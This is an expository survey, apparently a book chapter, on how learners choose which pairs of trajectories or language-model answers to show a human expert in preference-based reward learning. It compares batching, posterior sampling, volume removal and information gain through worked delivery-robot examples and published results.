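Generating new candidates for each query makes the expert wait. When Biyik and colleagues optimised each query from scratch after every answer, each one took an average of 36 seconds in a driving task and 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer. Choosing ten queries at once from the pool of random runs took about three seconds per query. The comparison overstates the benefit of batching, as they acknowledge, because the slower method also had to create its trajectories. Batching also lets several people who want the same thing answer at the same time.

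The cost is that the answer to the first question in a batch can't influence the second. If the learner just takes the ten queries with the highest scores, it may ask nearly the same question ten times. Biyik and colleagues avoid this with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. For a batch of two queries with usefulness q₁ and q₂ and similarity s (from 0 to 1), its score is

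q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

Two nearly identical queries, with a similarity of 0.95, get about a tenth of the score of two equally useful but unrelated queries. For larger batches, the learner repeatedly adds the query that most raises the batch's score. A simpler alternative, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar remaining queries and discards the less useful one.

Biyik and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks with 100 simulated reward functions each. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth, the lunar lander. Taking the top ten scores was the worst method overall. In the driving task, larger batches took less time per query but needed more queries to learn the same amount. Since the first few answers are usually the most informative, they suggest starting with small batches and making them larger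 later. They also tested successive elimination with ten people. Judged by eye, the learned behaviour was sensible after about 70 answers in the driving task and 100 in a task where a robot tossed an object into a basket.

### CRED: planning new routes in new surroundings

CRED, the system that Tung and colleagues published in 2026, replans for every question and also changes the environment in which the robot moves. For each question, the learner goes through these steps:

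1. Propose an environment, such as a street map with a different surface on some of the streets.
2. Draw weights from the posterior and keep the most dissimilar ones, as measured by cosine similarity.
3. Plan the best trajectory in that environment for each set of weights kept.
4. Score every pair of trajectories by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights, and keep the best pair.
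5. Use the score to choose another environment, and repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.
6. Show the expert the best pair found in any environment.

For step 5, the learner uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and next picks the environment with the highest μ + κσ, where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and κ sets how strongly the search favours unfamiliar environments.

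Another way to deal with Alice's problem is to change the environment. If the shortest route on the real map is fully paved, every draw may lead to it. Turning one of its streets into grass forces the robot to choose between crossing the grass and taking a longer route, and the owner's answer shows how much grass matters. In the lunar lander task the learner varied the wind, and in the coffee task it moved the objects on the table.

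The method needs a lot of computing. For example, with ten sets of weights and 20 environments, a single question would take 200 planning runs and 900 scored pairs. Step 2 is also a fairly crude filter. It could easily drop either the grass-averse or the grass-tolerant weights because the cosine between them is so high.

#### Results with simulated experts

Tung and colleagues simulated ten experts with very different weights. They measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values, where 1 is a perfect match. CRED had the highest final accuracy on all three tasks: 0.998 on the lunar lander, 0.979 on the coffee task and 0.906 on navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions on the lander and within ten on the coffee task.

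One of the two comparison methods picked the most informative pair from a pool of random rollouts. The other, the mean belief policy, planned for the average of the posterior and took a random action 25% of the time. It levelled off at about 0.6 and produced no informative queries after roughly the eighth question. Planning from a single estimate and adding random actions evidently gave the experts too little to choose between.

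CRED was slower or less accurate on every task when environment design was removed, and also when it kept environment design but planned from the average belief instead of from draws. Choosing environments at random was also worse than searching for informative ones, except on navigation, where random rollouts in random environments did about as well as CRED. Those rollouts also beat candidates planned from draws in random environments. Tung and colleagues point out that the random rollouts didn't have to reach the goal, so they could cover a wider range of features.

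The 2025 paper gives a more direct test of planning from draws. Tung and colleagues trained each method on one set of maps and then measured how much reward its policies lost on new ones, compared with the best possible policy:

| Source of candidates | Grid maps, % lost | Street maps, % lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean belief policy | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Mean belief policy with environment design | 4.77 | 3.49 |
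| Planned from draws | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| Planned from draws with environment design (CRED) | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Planning from draws in a fixed environment did no better than random rollouts, so there is no sign here that posterior draws are enough on their own. Environment design without the draws didn't help much either. Only CRED, which combines the two, clearly improved on the rest. Results varied widely around these averages, and CRED's lead over all the other methods was statistically significant only on the grid maps.

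#### Results with people

For the 2026 study, Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people. Each person used three systems on the coffee and navigation tasks, answering six queries per task with each system. The systems were CRED, random rollouts in random environments, and the mean belief policy in a fixed environment. The researchers told participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, which let them check the learned reward against a known answer. The study therefore tested how well people could convey a preference they had been given, which may be easier than conveying their own.

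The table gives medians, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) in brackets:

| Measure | CRED | Random rollouts | Mean belief policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, coffee task | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |
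| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |

CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random rollouts on reward correlation in the coffee task. That is surprising, because the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for random rollouts. Both systems had a few outliers on that task, and Tung and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't follow the instructions.

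In the navigation task, random rollouts did much worse with human participants than expected from the simulations. A simulated expert can score any run by adding up its features, however strange the run looks, but a person has to make sense of a robot that wanders about and may never reach its goal. Participants rated pairs of random rollouts the hardest to choose between. High accuracy with a simulated expert is therefore weak evidence that a source of candidates will work with people.

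The study can't show how much of CRED's success came from sampling the posterior. Unlike the random rollouts, CRED's planned trajectories reached the goal, and CRED searched for informative environments instead of picking them at random. The mean belief policy had only one environment, so it also differed from CRED in more than its trajectories. A fairer test of the draws would show people planned candidates and random rollouts in the same environments and require both to reach the goal.

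## Showing two draws directly

CRED plans for many draws and then scores every pair of results. A simpler learner draws twice from its posterior, works out the best behaviour under each draw and shows the expert both. It doesn't need to score pairs, because the draws already reflect what is uncertain. Two draws will often lead to different routes while the posterior over how much the owner minds grass is wide, and usually to the same route once it has narrowed.

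### Drawing policies instead of rewards

Wilson and colleagues tested an early form of this rule in 2012. Their learner draws policies and has no model of the reward. Each policy is a complete set of parameters θ for a controller, so the learner can run it without planning. The expert watches two short runs from the same start and picks the one that looks more like the behaviour they have in mind.

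The response model is therefore about similarity. The distance between two runs is the gap between their states plus the gap between their actions, added up over all time steps. Let d(ξ, θ) be the average distance between run ξ and the runs that policy θ would produce from the same start. If θ is the expert's target policy, then

P(expert picks A over B | θ) = Φ((d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry one, and σ sets how error-prone the expert is. When A is σ closer to the target, the expert picks it 84% of the time.

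Leaving out the reward function saves planning but makes the model less flexible. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the target policy passes on the left. The model may then predict that the expert will prefer a clumsy run on the left to a flawless one on the right. A reward function could give flawless runs on either side the same score.

The simpler of their two selection rules, query by disagreement, picks a random starting state, draws two policies from the posterior and estimates how far apart their runs would be. If the distance exceeds about 1.6σ, the learner shows the expert the pair. Otherwise it tries another start, and after a fixed number of failures it shows the pair with the largest distance so far. At the 1.6σ threshold, the expert would recognise the target policy about 95% of the time if it were one of the two and its own runs hardly varied.

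The other rule, expected belief change, generates a set of pairs from posterior draws and keeps the pair whose answer should change the posterior most, averaged over the two possible answers. It took about ten times as long to compute.

Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with random queries, for which the learner drew policies from the prior and ignored all earlier answers. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. The random pairs were often hard to tell apart because large regions of the policy space produce nearly the same behaviour. Choosing queries also helped a lot when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart.

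It made little difference on the other two tasks. For the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself up into a handstand, random queries were enough to find the target policy after just 25 answers, which left little room for improvement. In the other task, keeping a bicycle upright, every run started close to balance. From there, bad controllers fail visibly and good ones are not rare, so random pairs were already informative.

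Expected belief change was only slightly better than query by disagreement, and had no advantage on the bicycle. Most of the benefit on Mountain Car and the cart therefore seems to come from using the posterior, which both rules do, and less from ranking the resulting pairs. A program that followed the learner's response model gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show whether people judge similarity by anything like a sum of distances.

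### Duelling posterior sampling

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues draw rewards, arguing that a learner with a reward model can get more out of each answer than one that models the policy directly. They also drop the assumption that the learner can simulate its world, so it has to learn the transition function as it goes. For each question, the learner takes these steps:

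1. Draw a set of rewards and a set of transition probabilities from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy for that draw by value iteration.
3. Draw again, independently, and find a second policy.
4. Run both policies and ask the expert which run is better.
5. Update the beliefs about transitions from what happened in the runs, and the beliefs about rewards from the answer.

Updating the transitions only takes counting: the learner records how often each action in each state led to each next state. The rewards are harder, because the expert gives one answer about a whole run and the learner has to work out which steps deserve the credit. It describes each run by the number of times it took each action in each state, and then fits a linear regression:

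M = λI + Σ x xᵀ  and  r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y x

For each past comparison, x is the difference between the two lists of counts and y is ½ or −½, depending on the answer. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant of at least 1 that keeps the estimates small while data are scarce. The learner draws its next rewards from a Gaussian centred on the estimate r̂, with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹.

Suppose λ is 1 and the expert has answered one question. The preferred run took action a two more times than the other run and action b two fewer times, and was otherwise the same. The estimated reward becomes 0.11 for a and −0.11 for b. Apart from the scaling factor, the variance of the gap between the two rewards falls to a ninth of what it was. The variance of their sum doesn't change, because the comparison gives no information about it. Most later draws will therefore give a a higher reward than b,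 but the overall level of the two rewards will still vary between draws.

### What the no-regret guarantee promises

Novoseller and colleagues also proved the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It concerns cumulative regret, for which the learner adds up the reward lost in every run it shows the expert, compared with the best policy. With high probability, the expected total after T time steps eventually grows no faster than

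S √(2 A T log A)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With six states and two actions this is about 10√T, so a hundred times as many steps bring only ten times as much regret. The term "no-regret" means that the average loss per step tends to zero. The learner still loses reward along the way.

The proof bounds the information ratio, which is the squared expected loss on a question divided by the information gained about the best policy. In the long run this ratio stays below SA/2, so the learner can't keep showing bad runs without learning from them. There is only a limited amount to learn about which policy is best, so losses must accumulate more slowly over time.

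The guarantee requires two strong assumptions about the expert. The first is additive utility, meaning that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps. An expert who judges a ride by its worst moment violates this assumption. The second is a linear link function, under which the probability of picking the better run rises in a straight line with the gap in reward. The probability has to stay between 0% and 100% even for the largest possible gap, so the line can't be steep. If the worst delivery route scored 10 below the best, the gap of 0.8 in the lawn example would give the owner at most a 54% chance of picking the better route, compared with 69% under the Bradley-Terry model.

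The result is also asymptotic, so it sets no limit on the loss during the first few dozen questions, which may be all a human expert is willing to answer.

The method also worked in simulations that broke the linear assumption. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on small random worlds, Mountain Car and RiverSwim. RiverSwim is a six-state problem with a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. The method clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with a learner that saw the true reward at every step. Most of the simulated experts followed the Bradley-Terry model. Versions of the method with a Gaussian process, for which there is no complete proof, often did best. On RiverSwim, most versions learned better from slightly unreliable answers than from the most reliable ones, because perfect answers made it harder to move on from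 the small reward.

### Good runs now or a good policy later

Cumulative regret is the right measure when every run happens in the real world and affects someone, such as a passenger in a car. If the learner records its candidates in a simulator, a bad run does no harm, so the right measure is the number of questions the learner needs.

These two aims conflict once the posterior narrows. In the delivery example, after the owner has picked the detour twice, the grass-averse guess has a probability of 88%. Two independent draws then lead to the same route 79% of the time, and an owner who sees the same recording twice has nothing to compare. If the learner instead redraws until the routes differ, it always gets a useful answer. But one of the two routes is then always the shortcut, which lowers a grass-averse owner's reward by 0.8, whereas independent draws lower it by only 0.19 per question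 on average. Redrawing is therefore better for saving questions, but independent draws are better for avoiding bad routes.

Learning the whole reward can require other pairs. Alice's assistant could book the best flight without knowing that she dislikes flying overnight, and it learned this only by asking her about two flights she didn't want.

Top-two sampling deals with the repeated choices in a simpler setting, where the learner tests one option at a time to find the best. In *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), the learner tests the current favourite with a fixed probability and otherwise tests its strongest rival. Plain posterior sampling would soon test the favourite almost every time, so it would take very long to confirm that the rival is worse. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise notes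 that algorithms built for low regret are not the most efficient way to find the best policy.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied the top-two idea to comparisons. Its method, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is designed for low simple regret, the reward lost by the final policy alone. Yet it chooses pairs exactly as duelling posterior sampling does, with two independent draws of rewards and transitions and no redraw if they lead to the same policy. The two methods differ mainly in what happens before and after the questioning.

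Before the first question, PSPL learns from old comparisons, taking into account how competent the rater who made them was. The parameter β describes how consistently the rater picks the run they consider better, and λ describes how close their idea of the reward is to the true one. A rater with a high β and a low λ consistently judges runs by a slightly wrong reward. After the last answer, PSPL plans its final policy for the most probable rewards and transitions.

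Agnihotri and colleagues approximate posterior draws by bootstrapping. For each draw, the learner keeps each new answer with 75% probability and each old one with 60% probability, adds some noise to the prior and finds the best-fitting parameters. Because each fit uses a different random subset of the answers, the fits vary more where there is less evidence.

PSPL's simple regret provably shrinks at least as fast as √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of a run and K the number of questions. Halving the bound takes four times as many questions. In simulations, PSPL ended with lower regret than duelling posterior sampling on RiverSwim and Mountain Car. On an image-generation task, where each trajectory is the chain of steps that turns noise into a picture, its images earned a higher final reward. Both methods choose pairs the same way and started from the same earlier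 comparisons, so PSPL's advantage must come from something else, perhaps its knowledge of how competent the rater was.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use different draws for the two aims. After fitting a reward estimate θ̂ to the answers so far, their learner draws new reward parameters from

θ ~ N(α θ̂, β² V⁻¹)

V has the same role as M above, so the draws vary most in the directions that past comparisons have tested least. Here β is a scaling factor. With α = 1 the draws centre on the estimate, which keeps the behaviour good. With α = 0 they centre on zero, so the learner ignores what it believes the expert wants and pursues only what it is unsure about. If it knew the grass weight well and the asphalt weight poorly, about half of its draws would give asphalt a positive weight, and in those draws the robot would go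 out of its way to drive on asphalt. The owner would see some terrible routes, but the owner's answers would settle how much asphalt matters.

The learner plans one new policy per question instead of two, and pairs its run with one from the previous policy. With α = 1, total regret after T questions grows no faster than √(κd³T), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features. With α = 0, total regret may grow linearly with T, but the final policy falls short of the best one by at most about √(κd³/T). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm could achieve both bounds.

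The factor κ reflects how little information a predictable answer provides. It is about 5 if no two runs differ in reward by more than 0.8, as in the lawn example, and 57 if they can differ by as much as 4. These bounds assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is closer to common practice than the linear link.

### Collecting pairs first and asking later

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also propose asking in batches, so the expert doesn't have to wait for the planner after every pair. The learner keeps its reward estimate fixed while it collects pairs without asking about them. Each pair contains one run from a newly drawn policy and one from the same reference policy, the best under the current estimate. The batch ends when the determinant of V, a single measure of how much information the comparisons could provide across all directions, has grown by a set factor. The number of batches grows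 only with the logarithm of T.

Before asking, the learner thins the batch using D-optimal design, a standard method for planning experiments. It repeatedly adds the comparison that most increases the determinant of V. Suppose there are two features and V starts with 1 for each. Two comparisons that both vary the grass by one unit raise the determinant to 3, while one on grass and one on asphalt raise it to 4, so the method picks the second pair. It stops once the determinant reaches the value the whole batch would have given. This removes some questions, but in the worst case the learner still needs a number of answers proportional to T to keep its regret guarantee.

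In a test with a simulated cart and pole, the basic method and both batch versions, with and without the thinning, came close to a policy trained on the true reward. The version with D-optimal design reached the highest reward and needed far fewer answers. The expert was again a program, and the task was easy. To reduce noise, the expert compared five runs from each policy per round, which a person would find harder to judge than two single recordings.

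### Pairs of language-model answers

The same rule works for language models, with a prompt in place of the starting state and an answer in place of the trajectory. The learner generates several answers to the prompt instead of planning, and for each draw it picks the answer with the highest reward. Researchers in this field call the rule double Thompson sampling.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used this method to choose two of 100 answers to each prompt, with an ensemble of ten small reward networks as the posterior. If both draws picked the same answer, the learner redrew up to 30 times, then chose the second answer at random if they still matched. The method needed about a tenth of the queries to match the performance that ordinary sampling reached after 30,000. It also beat infomax, a rule that picks the pair for which the networks' predictions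 of the winner vary most. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers that were clearly poor.

Which rule is better depends on what the answers are for. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a chatbot that asks its users to compare two replies and a company that pays annotators to do so. Users need both replies to be good, but annotators can be shown bad ones. In both cases, the first reply is the best one under one draw. For users, the second reply is the best one under another draw. For annotators, it is the reply whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

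They tested both versions and a purely uncertainty-based rule on a summarisation task with simulated preferences. Two independent draws gave the best replies during learning, and the purely uncertainty-based rule gave the worst. Judged by the quality of the final model, the version for annotators learned fastest, followed by the uncertainty-based rule and then the two independent draws. So the best pairs for the final model contained one reply that was probably good and another that made the comparison informative.

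In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 study, now choose the pair with the most uncertain outcome. With fewer than 20,000 simulated preferences, their learner matched a standard method trained on 200,000. Part of that gain came from updating the language model throughout, and the comparison did not include double Thompson sampling. Constant updating may also reduce the weakness of infomax, because a model that keeps improving produces fewer poor answers to ask about.

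Double Thompson sampling did badly when Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used it to build a training set in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt, chose two answers by various rules and asked a large language model to judge them. They used the judged pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model.

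They also tried a reversed rule, which pairs the best answer under one draw with the worst answer under another. The table shows how much each rule improved on the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on a test of reward models:

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
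| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Reversed: one draw's best, another's worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant, so double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. The reversed rule did better than random choice on both, and models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs outperformed models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones.

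Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as expected, but it paired them with other good answers, and a model learns little from a small difference in quality. The judge's choice between a strong and a weak answer is often predictable, so it tells the learner little about what the expert wants, but the pair still gives DPO a clear example of what to imitate and what to avoid. In the second column, which bears more directly on learning preferences, infomax did about as well as the reversed rule, and double Thompson sampling came last.

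How much it hurts to pair two good answers also depends on the training method. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, but only on large datasets.

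## Scoring candidate pairs before showing one

Two independent draws can lead to the same route, and even when the routes differ, the expert may have almost no preference between them. Either way, the learner wastes a question. To avoid this, it can score every available pair before showing one, using its posterior draws to predict how the expert might answer. Researchers disagree about whether the score should measure what the learner would find out about the reward parameters, or only what it would find out about the behaviour the expert wants.

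Suppose a delivery robot has three routes to a customer. Route A is 4 long, all of it on grass. Route B is 6 long with 2 on grass, and route C is 9 long and fully paved. The cost of a route is its length plus w times its distance on grass, and its reward is minus the cost. The learner knows everything except w, which measures how much the owner minds grass, and it considers four values equally likely. The table shows the cost of each route and the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the owner picks the first route of each pair:

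| w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Best route | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 6.5 | 9 | A | 82% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 7.5 | 9 | A | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| 1.25 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | B | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | C | 12% | 5% | 27% |

Two of the four values make A the best route, so two independent draws lead to the same route with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. A learner that showed every pair it drew would waste more than a third of its first questions on pairs of identical routes.

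### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed choosing the pair whose answer removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. The learner searched through continuous trajectories for this pair instead of picking it from a pool. In a driving simulation, it found the desired reward faster than learners that did not choose their questions or did not create their own trajectories.

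"Volume" here means the total probability left after an answer when the learner applies Bayes' rule without rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the owner picks A over C, the four values of w keep 98%, 88%, 50% and 5% of their probability. The total falls from 1 to 0.60, so the answer removes a volume of 0.40. If the owner picks C, the answer removes 0.60.

The learner doesn't know which answer it will get. In the original form of the rule, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate it, the learner looks at the answer that would remove less volume and picks the pair for which this smaller amount is largest. Later versions average over the answers. Let p̄(q) be the chance of answer q averaged over M draws from the posterior:

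p̄(q) = (1/M) Σ_w P(q | w)

Answer q arrives with probability p̄(q) and removes a volume of 1 − p̄(q), so the expected volume removed is

Σ_q p̄(q) (1 − p̄(q)) = 1 − Σ_q p̄(q)²

The learner maximises this by minimising the sum of the squared average probabilities. With two options, the original and averaged versions rank all pairs in the same order, because both depend only on how close p̄ is to one half.

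Real experts make mistakes, but looking for an even split makes sense if the expert never does. The removed volume is then the share of possible weights that the answer rules out, and the best question rules out half of them whatever the answer. A-B would be the ideal question for an owner who never made mistakes, since either answer would eliminate two of the four values.

### Why an identical pair gets the top score

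In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues proved that no pair can score higher on volume removal than two copies of the same trajectory. The average probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so they can be written as ½ + d and ½ − d. The sum of their squares is

(½ + d)² + (½ − d)² = ½ + 2d²

This is smallest when d = 0. A pair of identical trajectories reaches this minimum, because the response model gives each option a 50% chance under every w. The same argument works for K options, where the smallest possible sum is 1/K.

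A pair of identical trajectories removes half the volume because either answer halves the probability of every w. But when the learner rescales the probabilities, they return to what they were before the question, so the learner gains no information from the answer.

In the route example, the sum of squares is 0.500 for an identical pair, 0.5005 for A-B, 0.521 for A-C and 0.550 for B-C. Volume removal therefore ranks the identical pair first and A-B a very close second, even though A-C is by far the most informative of these questions, as the next rule will show.

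Volume removal can give other pairs the same score as a pair of identical trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues compare two questions. In the first, both options are equally good under every possible w. In the second, half the values of w make one option an almost certain choice, and the other half make the other option almost certain. An expert would find the second question easy, and the answer would provide nearly a full bit of information, but volume removal scores both questions the same.

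Volume removal worked well in earlier research even though it gives the top score to pairs of identical trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best pair, which usually stops at a local optimum that may be more informative than an identical pair. Identical pairs also lose the top score if the expert can answer "about equal", but in the researchers' simulations learning was still slower with volume removal than with information gain.

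Volume removal also has a mathematical guarantee. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so learners normally look only one question ahead. Bıyık and Sadigh cite a proof that such a learner removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% as much volume, that means about three times as many questions. But ten pairs of identical trajectories in a row would remove 99.9% of the volume and leave the learner's beliefs unchanged. In the 2020 journal version of their work, Bıyık and colleagues accept that the guarantee is little evidence of how well the learner learns.

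### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about w:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely values of w have an entropy of 2 bits. If the owner picks A over C, the values' probabilities become 0.41, 0.37, 0.21 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 1.64 bits. If the owner picks C, it falls to 1.32 bits. The average entropy after an answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 1.51 bits, so the question has an information gain of 0.49 bits.

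The learner does not need to work out a new posterior for every pair and every possible answer. With M draws, it can calculate the same quantity from the answer probabilities alone:

I(w; q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [ M P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) ]

The fraction compares the chance of an answer under one draw with its average chance over all draws. For an owner with w = 0.25 who picks A over C, it is 0.98 / 0.60, or 1.63. If the two options are identical, the fraction is 1 for every draw and its logarithm is 0, so the pair gets the lowest possible score. The calculation takes about as much computation as volume removal.

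### The learner's uncertainty minus the expert's

Information gain is symmetric: the answer reveals as much about w as knowing w would reveal about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues use this to split the score into two parts:

I(w; q) = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)]

H(q) is the learner's uncertainty about what the expert will answer. H(q | w), which Bıyık and colleagues call the human's uncertainty, is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew w. It exists only because the expert sometimes errs. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the expert can give with confidence.

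The table shows both parts for each pair, in bits, alongside the sum that volume removal minimises:

| Pair | Sum of squares | Learner's uncertainty | Expert's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A-B | 0.5005 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| A-C | 0.521 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| B-C | 0.550 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

The learner can predict the answer to A-C slightly better than the answer to A-B. But A and C differ so much that most owners would have a clear preference, whereas many would be unsure between A and B. Volume removal scores pairs only by the learner's uncertainty, so it ranks A-B higher.

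The expert's uncertainty is an average over the posterior draws, so a question that is easy on average can still be impossible for a particular person. The learner's best question compares A and C, but an owner with w = 1.25 likes them equally and prefers B, which is not shown. This owner chooses at random, and if they choose A, the probability of the true w falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

The ranking also depends on how reliable the learner assumes the expert to be. If the learner multiplies every reward by β = 5 to model a much more careful owner, the information gain of A-B rises to 0.80 bits and that of A-C only to 0.70. A-B is now the better question, because a careful owner can tell A and B apart and the answer splits the four values evenly. A learner that misjudges its expert's reliability may therefore choose a less informative question, even if it uses the correct formula.

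Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people are also unsure when two options are too far apart, because they have no common basis for comparing them. The usual response model instead predicts that a wider gap always makes the choice easier, so information gain tends to favour very different options.

Their alternative describes each option as a point in space and assumes that the expert prefers the option nearer to an ideal point w. The expert judges both distances with some error, and the error grows with the distance. For options at points p and q,

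P(expert picks p | w) = Φ( (|w − q|² − |w − p|²) / (σ₀ √(|w − q|⁴ + |w − p|⁴)) )

where Φ is an S-shaped curve and σ₀ sets the size of the errors. Suppose the options lie on either side of the learner's estimate, and the expert's ideal is one unit from it in the direction of p. If σ₀ = 1 and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the expert picks p 84% of the time when each option is one unit from the estimate. The figure drops to 61% when the options are a tenth of a unit away, and also when they are ten units away.

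Under this model, information gain favors pairs that are a moderate distance apart. It is plausible that people struggle with very different options, but Nadagouda and colleagues assume this rather than derive it from measurements of people's answers.

### Bıyık's simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving on a road with another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a Fetch robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random true rewards and simulated an expert for each. In every task, information gain brought the learner's estimate closer to the true weights with fewer questions. The simulated experts also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially early on, when a mistake can mislead the learner most. Compared with random pairs,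 though, information gain reduced wrong answers only slightly.

User studies then compared the same two rules, volume removal and information gain. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Before each task, participants ranked a list of features described in plain language, which encouraged them to judge consistently. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

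After every question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't tell apart, while information gain mostly avoided this. The difference in how often they could tell the options apart was significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch arm.

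At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two more trajectories, each planned for the reward learned using one of the rules. They significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues skipped this step for the Fetch arm because planning its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

These studies are small, but they tested whether people find the chosen questions easier, which simulations can't test. They also checked the outcome by asking people about the robot's behaviour instead of comparing weights. They compared information gain only with volume removal, so they don't show how it would compare with random pairs or with two independent draws. The options came from a stock of 500,000 pairs of random runs, so participants did not judge candidates planned from the posterior.

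CRED combines planned candidates with information gain, and Tung and colleagues' 2025 paper gives some evidence on how well this works. With ten simulated experts, CRED's questions had higher information gain than those of the other methods during the first ten rounds, and the learner's uncertainty fell further. A selection rule can only choose from the pairs it has, so if the robot had never recorded route C, its best question would have been A-B, with less than half the information gain of A-C.

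Information gain is now the usual choice when there are few reward parameters. Zhou and Biyik call it the state of the art for that case and use the same formula for neural networks, where the simpler infomax rule has been more common. The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking the expert.

Information gain has no guarantee like the one for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues claimed one in 2019 but withdrew it in the journal version. The proof requires that a question never become more valuable as other answers come in, which isn't true of information gain. For example, a question about something the learner is 99% sure of has little value, but it becomes worth asking if a surprising answer to another question leaves the learner only 50% sure.

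### After the first answer

Suppose the learner asks about A and C and the owner picks A. The four values of w then have probabilities of 0.41, 0.37, 0.21 and 0.02, and two independent draws lead to the same route 64% of the time, up from 37.5%. Scoring now matters more because most unscored pairs would be duplicates.

The scores have also fallen. A-B now has an information gain of 0.10 bits and B-C has 0.08. A-C, the question the owner has just answered, has the highest score at 0.21 bits. This is because the learner assumes that answers are independent given w, so it treats a repeated question as getting a new answer with a separate chance of error. A real person would probably remember the first answer and repeat it. The learner would then count the same evidence twice and become too confident. It is safer to remove a pair once the expert has judged it, in which case A-B would come next.

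### Maximum regret

Volume removal and information gain both measure how much the robot would learn about w. But the owner cares about the route, and the robot takes route A whether w is 0.25 or 0.75, so telling those two values apart would not improve this delivery.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. They measured how far each set was from the true weights and how much worse the resulting path was than the best path. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths were bunched at a few values because many different weights led to the same path.

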